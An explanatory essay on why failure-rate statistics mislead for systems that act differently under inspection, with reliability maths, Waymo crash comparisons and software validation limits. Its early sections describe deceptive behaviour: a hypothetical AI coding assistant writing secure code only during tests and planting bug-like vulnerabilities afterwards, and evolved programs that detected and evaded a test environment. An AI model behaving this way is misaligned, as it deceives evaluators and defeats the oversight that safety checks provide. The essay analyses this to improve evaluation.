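# Why failure-rate statistics break down for deceptive systems

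## What a safety record is meant to show

A safety record compares the number of failures with the amount of use. Engineers and regulators use these records to decide whether a machine is fit for service. An airline can cite hours flown, a carmaker miles driven, and a software company tasks completed, and each will argue that a low count of past failures predicts a low count of future ones. This argument has worked well for many kinds of machine, but it assumes that the machine is as likely to fail when nobody is checking as when somebody is. People seldom state this assumption because most machines meet it without anyone's effort.

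Suppose two machines do the same job, and inspectors have checked each one 10,000 times without seeing a failure. One machine works equally well whether or not it is being inspected. The other detects inspections, perhaps from the inspectors' equipment, and works properly until they leave. Between inspections, it fails at one job in ten. The two records are identical, so no calculation from the records alone can tell the machines apart, and another 10,000 checks of the same sort would not help. The inspectors would have to know something else, such as how the machines work inside or what they do between visits.

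### Failures, rates and exposure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Correct service means doing what the system is for, which may differ from what its written specification describes. A system can therefore follow its specification exactly and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Faults, which cause failures, can lie dormant for years, so a system that has not yet failed may still contain many of them.

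The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use that the count covers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026). The exposure behind that rate is about 3.3 trillion miles. A count without its exposure can mislead in either direction. In the first half of 2026, deaths fell by 2.5% while miles driven rose by 0.8%, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, so the death rate fell by slightly more than the number of deaths did.

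Failures can naturally be counted per mile for cars, but other systems need other units. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only after something else has gone wrong, they prefer the probability of failure each time it is needed. For an AI model that answers questions or writes code, the obvious unit is the task.

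Testing is use that someone arranges in order to learn how a system behaves, and deployment is real use. The boundary between them is less clean than it sounds, since an operator can also monitor a system in deployment or check a sample of its work. With these terms in place, the usual argument from a safety record has three steps:

1. Observers have watched the system through a known amount of use.
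2. In that use they recorded few failures, or none.
3. Therefore the system's failure rate in future use lies below some level.

The first two steps report what happened, and the third is an inference. After 10,000 checks without a failure, the standard calculation (3 divided by the number of checks) puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That conclusion is fair for the sound machine in the example. The other machine fails in one in ten unobserved jobs, which is more than 300 times the calculated limit.

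Littlewood and Strigini describe predictions of this sort as sophisticated extrapolation. They work only if future failures arise in the same way as recorded ones, which requires test cases that are statistically representative of real use. A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Matching this profile is hard in practice, and the machine that recognises inspections shows that even a match may not be enough. Inspectors could give that machine exactly its ordinary jobs, in their ordinary proportions, and its record would stay clean as long as it could detect the inspectors.

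### Four ways to fail

Whether the third step is sound depends a lot on what makes the system fail. Hardware wears out, and the physical world interferes with it. For example, a cosmic ray may strike a memory chip and corrupt a stored number, which is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict an individual strike, but the rate of strikes depends on physical conditions, not on whether an inspector is present. Enough hours of observation will therefore give a good estimate of the rate.

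A design fault is a mistake in a system's construction that causes a failure only when a particular input reaches it. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the software that prepares flight plans for UK air traffic controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the cause to a three-letter code. While searching for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, the software selected a waypoint with the code DVL. Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota share that code, and the airline's plan contained the one in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it, treated the data as corrupt and took itself out of service. The backup then received the same plan and failed in the same way.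 Both failures happened within about 20 seconds, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

Until that day the software had caused no delays. It has processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018, according to NATS, the company that runs it. One failure in so many plans is still a very low rate, and in that sense the clean record was not misleading. The fault had been there all along, but it took a rare combination of waypoints to trigger it, and that combination arose for routing reasons unrelated to who was watching. The case also shows one way design faults differ from random hardware faults. A spare copy protects well against a cosmic ray, which is unlikely to hit both copies at once, but not against a mistake that both copies share.

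An outsider can also make a system fail. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of an intruder who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer, causing errors that let him get past its security. The intruder chooses when to attack, and will presumably do so when the computer is unguarded. A long period without attacks is therefore weak evidence about a future in which someone has more reason to attack. But the person choosing the moment is outside the system. The memory chip reacts to heat in the same way whoever applies it, so the owner can learn how vulnerable the computer is by attacking it first.

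That remedy is much less dependable when the system itself makes the choice. A strategic failure is a harmful act whose timing or form depends on the chance of being caught. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI coding assistant that a company tests before release. If the assistant has acquired aims that its developers would reject, it might write secure code throughout the tests and insecure code afterwards. It might also favour security holes that look like honest mistakes, so anyone who finds one may record it as an ordinary bug.

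Older classifications have no obvious place for an AI system that came to misbehave selectively through its training, without anyone wanting it to. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, every malicious fault is the work of a person, who might plant a logic bomb or break in from outside. The AI system's fault would have an innocent origin, but its failures would look like sabotage. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and in what they call misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake has no adversary. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that testing and other standard safety practices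 can greatly reduce the risk from mistakes because nobody is working against the tests. The three-step argument also fits mistakes best.

### Deception without a mind

A deceptive system behaves acceptably when it expects a check, and otherwise pursues something its evaluators would reject. Here, "expects" and "pursues" describe behaviour and don't imply a mind. A system expects a check if it acts differently when there are signs of one, and it pursues an outcome if its behaviour reliably tends to bring it about.

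Very simple systems can meet this description. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then unexpectedly began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they met them, so they looked dead in the test.

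Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment along each line of descent and removing the fast organisms there.

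No programmer wrote this trick, and the organisms could not have intended it. Ofria's test removed the organisms that were fast while being tested and left those that were fast only at other times. Kovařík and colleagues point out that some weeds have come to resemble the crops around them in much the same way, because farmers removed the ones that looked different. They argue that a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically for an evaluation to go wrong.

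Philosophers have commonly required, for deception, a deliberate attempt to make someone believe a falsehood. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts that idea to algorithms. It calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to act as though a false proposition were true but does not itself operate as though it were true. A machine that recognises inspections and works properly only during them meets this definition, because inspectors leave it in service as though it worked properly, but it behaves differently between visits. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs and does not require that the system aim to produce them.

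Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, use a stricter definition of deception, in which an agent must mislead another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. They urge researchers to be careful with mental language when experiments cannot establish both conditions. That is sensible advice for describing what an AI system believes or wants, but the statistical problem does not depend on the system's beliefs or wants. Ofria's test gave him wrong answers about replication rates, and it would have done so whatever the organisms privately represented, if anything.

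The remedy depends partly on how sophisticated the deception is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from the study of animals that runs from passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, through conditioned deception to the tactical deception seen in primates and crows. A stick insect cannot change its disguise when a bird searches differently, but a tactical deceiver may adapt to a new kind of check. Researchers worry most about this kind of deception in AI.

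### Incompetence and unfamiliar inputs

Many systems do worse in deployment than in testing without deceiving anyone. Incompetence is the easiest case to recognise, because an incompetent system also fails during testing. A language model makes this kind of error when it invents a plausible reference because it has no access to the real one. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, suggest three observable signs that together distinguish deception from such errors: the false signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, it recurs in similar circumstances, and controlled experiments show that it changes what people believe and do. An invented reference that happens to please one user does not show this pattern.

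Failures on unfamiliar inputs are harder to distinguish from deception, because they too can produce a clean record in testing and a poor one afterwards. Suppose a security camera fails in the dark, but its inspectors test it only by day. They will record no failures, even though the camera fails every night. The fault depends on darkness and not on whether an inspector is present, so a single test at midnight would reveal it. The right remedy is better coverage of the operational profile.

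In principle, we can distinguish these cases by giving the system the same job twice and changing only the signs that someone is checking. An incompetent system does the job badly both times, and the camera fails in the dark both times. A deceptive system does the job well when it finds signs of a check and may do something else when it finds none. This comparison is hard to carry out in practice because someone has to observe the system without it finding any sign that it is being observed. A safety record usually lacks this comparison and contains only what happened while people were looking. If the system may be deceptive, a clean record of this kind leaves open how it behaves when it finds no sign of a check.

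## Accident rates and the miles-driven argument for autonomous vehicles

The argument from a safety record works relatively well for driverless taxis. A serious crash damages cars and often injures people, so somebody notices it even when no inspector is there. That removes much of the worry about what the system does unobserved, and leaves the statistical question of how many miles a car must drive before we can infer much about its failure rate.

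### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same chance F of failing in every mile, and a failure in one mile does not change the chance of a failure in another. The chance of completing one mile without failing is R = 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles without failing is Rⁿ. If F is 1 in 100, the car has a 37% chance of completing 100 miles without failing, but only a 5% chance of completing 300.

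We can use this to reason backwards from a clean record. If a car has completed 300 miles without failing, then either its failure rate is below about 1 in 100, or it has had luck that such a car would have only 5% of the time. The confidence level, C, is the chance that a car with reliability R would have failed at least once by now:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

To find how many failure-free miles a claim requires, rearrange this to Rⁿ = 1 − C and take logarithms:

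n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When F is small, ln(R) is very close to −F, so n ≈ 3/F. Conversely, after n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gave the limit of 3 in 10,000 for the machine that passed 10,000 inspections.

The 95% confidence level means that a car failing at the limiting rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. The chance that this particular car is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed about the car beforehand. Bayesian treatments of driving data include that prior belief explicitly.

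### How many miles a proof would take

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

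Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 200 times the human rate. The cars may have been far safer than that, but they had not driven enough miles to show it.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. Any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, and its operator must then estimate the fatality rate from the number of deaths. A count of x rare events has a standard deviation of roughly √x, so the relative error shrinks as the count grows. A 95% confidence interval of ±20% requires 1.96/√x to equal 0.2, which means 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same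 100 cars.

Regulators may care more about whether the cars are better than people. Suppose they really are 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. If H is the human rate and λ is the car's, the distance needed to show the difference at 95% confidence is

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

which comes to about 5 billion miles. Even then, a car that truly was 20% better would have only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. The gap between the two rates is squared in the formula, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove: a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

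Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and they need far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
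| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The RAND report "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies. It was about proving safety before the cars went on sale. A company that already runs a large autonomous taxi service collects miles much faster than a test fleet does.

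### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, says on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total is close to RAND's 275 million and well above the 161 million miles that the table lists for showing a modest improvement in injuries.

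Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Its published percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 80 in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 183 with any reported injury. The 95% intervals below are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
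|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Each interval lies far below its benchmark, so the differences are not plausibly due to chance. Although Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, 271 million miles are enough to show this, because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller group and large differences take fewer miles to detect than small ones. The more serious worry is errors in the benchmark itself, which the intervals do not account for.

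*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo and its competitors. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents that were not really crashes, and incidents in which a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver.

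Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes.

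Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo and checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal records. Those signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had ruled out. They found an overall reduction of 68%, which is smaller than Waymo's 82% but covers an earlier period and includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81%.

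### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. On 19 January 2025, a fast-moving SUV caused a six-car pileup in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo stopped at a red light. One person died and five were injured, according to *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, according to *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the same newsletter. In August 2026, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

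The number may be higher. More recently, a truck in Phoenix hit a stationary Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. Waymo said the truck was going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road.

The San Francisco and Tempe deaths fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while the Dallas death came later and in a city outside the data. With two deaths on record, the zero-failure formula no longer applies, because it gives the chance of seeing no failures at all. The replacement adds up the chances of seeing none, one or two. If m is the number of deaths we should expect over the whole distance, the chance of two or fewer is very nearly

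e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

This probability falls to 5% when m is about 6.3. With no deaths, only the e^(−m) term remains, and it falls to 5% when m is 3, which is the rule of three. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles therefore give an upper limit of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, the limit would have been 1.1, about the same as the national death rate. To bring the limit down to RAND's 1.09 after two deaths, the fleet would need to drive a total of about 580 million miles with no further deaths.

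The national rate includes every death that a human driver was involved in but did not cause, so the Waymo count should include these deaths even if the Waymo cars did not cause them. Counting zero failures for Waymo would be reasonable if the national rate also left out deaths that the human driver did not cause.

The national rate is also a poor match because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with about a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is encouraging for Waymo, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical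 significance, and the benchmark covers earlier years and leaves out Atlanta. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS studied, but drivers at the human rate would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation in which its software replaced drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both arguments are sensible, since much of what prevents serious injuries should also prevent deaths. But neither would reveal a rare kind of failure that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries, and only far more miles could rule that out directly.

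### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars do not drive a representative sample of American miles. They use urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and its cities have hardly any snow. Both comparisons partly correct for this by leaving freeways out of the human figures. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

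Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the missing adjustment makes them look worse than they are. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars keep to slower roads, the comparison may make them look safer than they are. Nobody has published the mileage figures that would settle either point.

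The results also apply only to the kinds of road they cover. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended passenger freeway rides in every city that had them, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. No one could have used the company's good record on city streets to estimate how its cars would handle roadworks on a freeway.

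A second difficulty is that Waymo keeps changing its software. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo replies that researchers studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each new version before release. These are good reasons to accept the record as a description of how the fleet has performed, but weaker reasons to use it as a prediction, since a new version may contain a fault that no earlier one had.

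An update does not always fix the fault it is meant to fix. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The November incidents happened after those corrections. They caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in any of Waymo's three comparisons even if the comparisons had covered freeways.

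This problem becomes more manageable for common kinds of crash as the fleet grows. The previous release, Waymo (2026), covered more than 220 million miles up to the end of March and reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82%, almost the same as the latest ones. The figures agree partly because the two releases share about four-fifths of their miles. But the fleet now drives roughly 50 million miles in three months, as many as the whole IIHS study covered. Over that distance, there would be about 190 injury crashes at the human rate and about 34 at Waymo's recent rate. A software change that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up in the injury figures within a few months, but a change that affected only deaths could go unnoticed for years.

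Differences in reporting mostly make driverless cars look worse than they are relative to human drivers. IIHS notes that people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Companies must report even quite minor driverless-car crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries but not for unreported airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the true human rates for those two kinds of crash are probably somewhat higher than the benchmarks.

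Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, which matches the way police count vehicles but works in the company's favour. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a Waymo that was not approved for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo's position contributed to the crash, but the comparison would exclude the crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Among 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment, the newsletter found only two in which nothing hit the Waymo.

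Driverless cars also travel empty part of the time, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better, because there are fewer people to injure. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference in injury rates, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes are down by about as much as injury crashes.

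### Why the method suits driving

The main reason to trust these figures is that crashes can be counted even when no inspector is there to see them. The other driver, the police and passers-by may all witness a crash, and Waymo's cars record their surroundings as they drive. Teoh and colleagues assumed that the federal records included every fatal crash, because any fatal crash would have attracted so much press attention. That assumption is safe for deaths but less safe for small collisions, which is a good reason to compare injuries and airbag deployments instead.

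Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their crashes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began requiring reports nationwide under its Standing General Order. Companies must report any crash that involves an alleged injury or a deployed airbag if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can compare its list with the government's.

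Companies do not have to disclose how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, and Waymo was the only one whose figures allowed the IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Other companies reveal much less. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened.

Companies can also give incomplete accounts of crashes. In 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Regulators later found discrepancies in the company's account, which contributed to General Motors' decision to close the project, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Although the company's account was incomplete, the car itself did nothing to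 conceal the crash.

Waymo's miles also come from ordinary service, including both the trips passengers asked for and the driving between them. The situations in its record therefore arise about as often as they do in the service itself. In 2016, a developer would have had to infer the safety of a future service without operators from test drives that usually had a trained operator ready to take over. Waymo's record becomes less representative when the service changes, such as when it moves into a new city or onto a new kind of road.

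Finally, nothing suggests that these cars drive differently when someone is watching. Their known mistakes have ordinary triggers, such as roadworks, flooded streets and stopped school buses. In 48 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and where the Waymo may have been at fault, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. Even if a car did drive worse when nobody was watching, the overall crash rate would still be right, because companies must report crashes from every mile of service.

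## Extrapolating failure rates for safety-critical software

A large taxi fleet has enough crashes for its operator to measure how often they happen. Some safety-critical software must fail so rarely that nobody could measure its failure rate this way, and engineers have to extrapolate from much shorter tests. The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

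Littlewood and Strigini explain why such an extreme target is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about nine hours a day for 30 years, together they fly roughly 100 million hours. A system that only just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet during that time. An aircraft has many critical systems, and with ten of them the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 63%.

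Showing that a system meets the target is much harder. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure. The 1,000 aircraft would need 900 years to accumulate that many hours between them, but regulators have to decide before the aircraft carry passengers.

### Testing and repairing

Developers repair the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. A reliability-growth model takes the times between successive failures and estimates how reliable the program is now and how fast it is improving. Littlewood and Strigini give these results for a command and control system, with both times in the same units:

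| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find and repair the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most growth models ignore.

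In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach aviation's level of reliability by this route. Their target was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For software that handles ten inputs a second, that means fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. They fitted a growth model to test data from six programs. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, which is fast progress. Even at that pace, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume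 that the trend over the first few faults would continue until the target was reached.

### What a failure-free test can show

Suppose the developers have stopped making changes, and the final version has run for t₀ hours without failing. If we knew its failure rate, λ, the chance that it would run for another t hours without failing would be e^(−λt). Since we don't, we have to average this over all the rates that are still plausible after the test. This requires a prior, which is the probability we gave to each rate before we saw any results.

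Someone with no idea about λ might start by treating every rate as equally likely. A program with rate λ passes the test with probability e^(−λt₀), so high rates become much less plausible afterwards. The updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000, and about a one in a million chance of running for another billion. To get an even chance of a billion more hours, we would first have to test it for a billion hours without a failure.

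Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is really this ignorant about a carefully developed program. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already give it a 46% chance, which the test raises to 50%.

Butler and Finelli reach much the same conclusion without using priors. They imagine running copies of a system until one fails. A single copy that just meets their requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

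### How much the prior contributes

A short test can support a strong claim only if the engineers had good reason for confidence before it started. One possible reason is the developer's record on earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we begin with no idea of the success rate, and n projects in a row meet their reliability targets, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

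Even an expert with good evidence will struggle to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only one or two judgements that the expert is willing to make. Of all the priors that fit those judgements, the analyst then uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes an expert who is 99% confident that a safety system fails less than once in every 2,000 times it is needed. Before any testing, the expert has to assume a failure chance of about 1 in 95, because the remaining 1% of doubt could mean that the system always fails. After only 50 successful tests, the figure improves to about 1 in 1,750. That figure relies almost entirely on the expert's judgement, since 50 tests alone would support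 a limit of only about 1 in 17. Further testing cannot bring the figure below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before road testing, that their car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. They want to be 95% confident that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. The worst prior that fits their belief puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly one hundredth of the human rate and 10% on a rate just above the human rate.

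The engineers therefore start with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and need 19 to 1. If H is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((H − ε)n). This factor has to equal 19/9, or about 2.1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (H − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

RAND's calculation, which uses no prior, required 275 million miles. The engineers need fewer because they started with odds of 9 to 1, which the driving only roughly doubles. After the same 69 million miles, someone who started at 50% confidence would reach 68%, and someone who started at 10% would reach only 19%. Getting from 10% to 95% would take 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

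The result is therefore only as good as the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one reason could be a backup system simple enough to verify by conventional methods. That is good evidence against ordinary design faults, but much weaker evidence that a system is not deceptive.

Once failures occur, the method also requires far more driving than RAND's approach. After 43 deaths, engineers with the same 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles, rather than 5 billion, to show a death rate 20% below the human one. Under the worst prior in this case, a car that meets the engineers' goal almost never kills anyone, so each death is strong evidence that the car hasn't met it.

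Software updates weaken the evidence too. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles, and the engineers are 99% sure that the new one is at least as safe. The new version must still drive about 19 million miles without a death before they can make the same claim for it. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because their confidence in the new version comes entirely from its resemblance to the old one.

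### The dispute over "proven in use"

Software already in wide use may have run for far longer than any test could last. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, developers can cite that experience to justify using the software in a new product as "proven in use". An annex sets out how much prior use they need, based on the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For a system that operates continuously, 95% confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours at the highest of the four safety levels and 30 million at the second lowest.

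Few companies have such records. The 2013 post *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, sent to an engineers' mailing list, reported a general view that companies were unlikely to have good enough data even for the second-lowest level. Germany's national committee considered the standard's criteria inappropriate. Supporters of statistical evaluation have also criticised the annex. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) called its guidance sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out to replace it.

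Extrapolating a failure rate from past hours of operation is difficult largely because of the conditions it requires. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, every hour must come from exactly the same version of the software, the new use must match the old one, and someone must have noticed every failure. Engineers can't relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence, because a small change in the input can make a program behave completely differently, so a small change in use can greatly change its failure rate.

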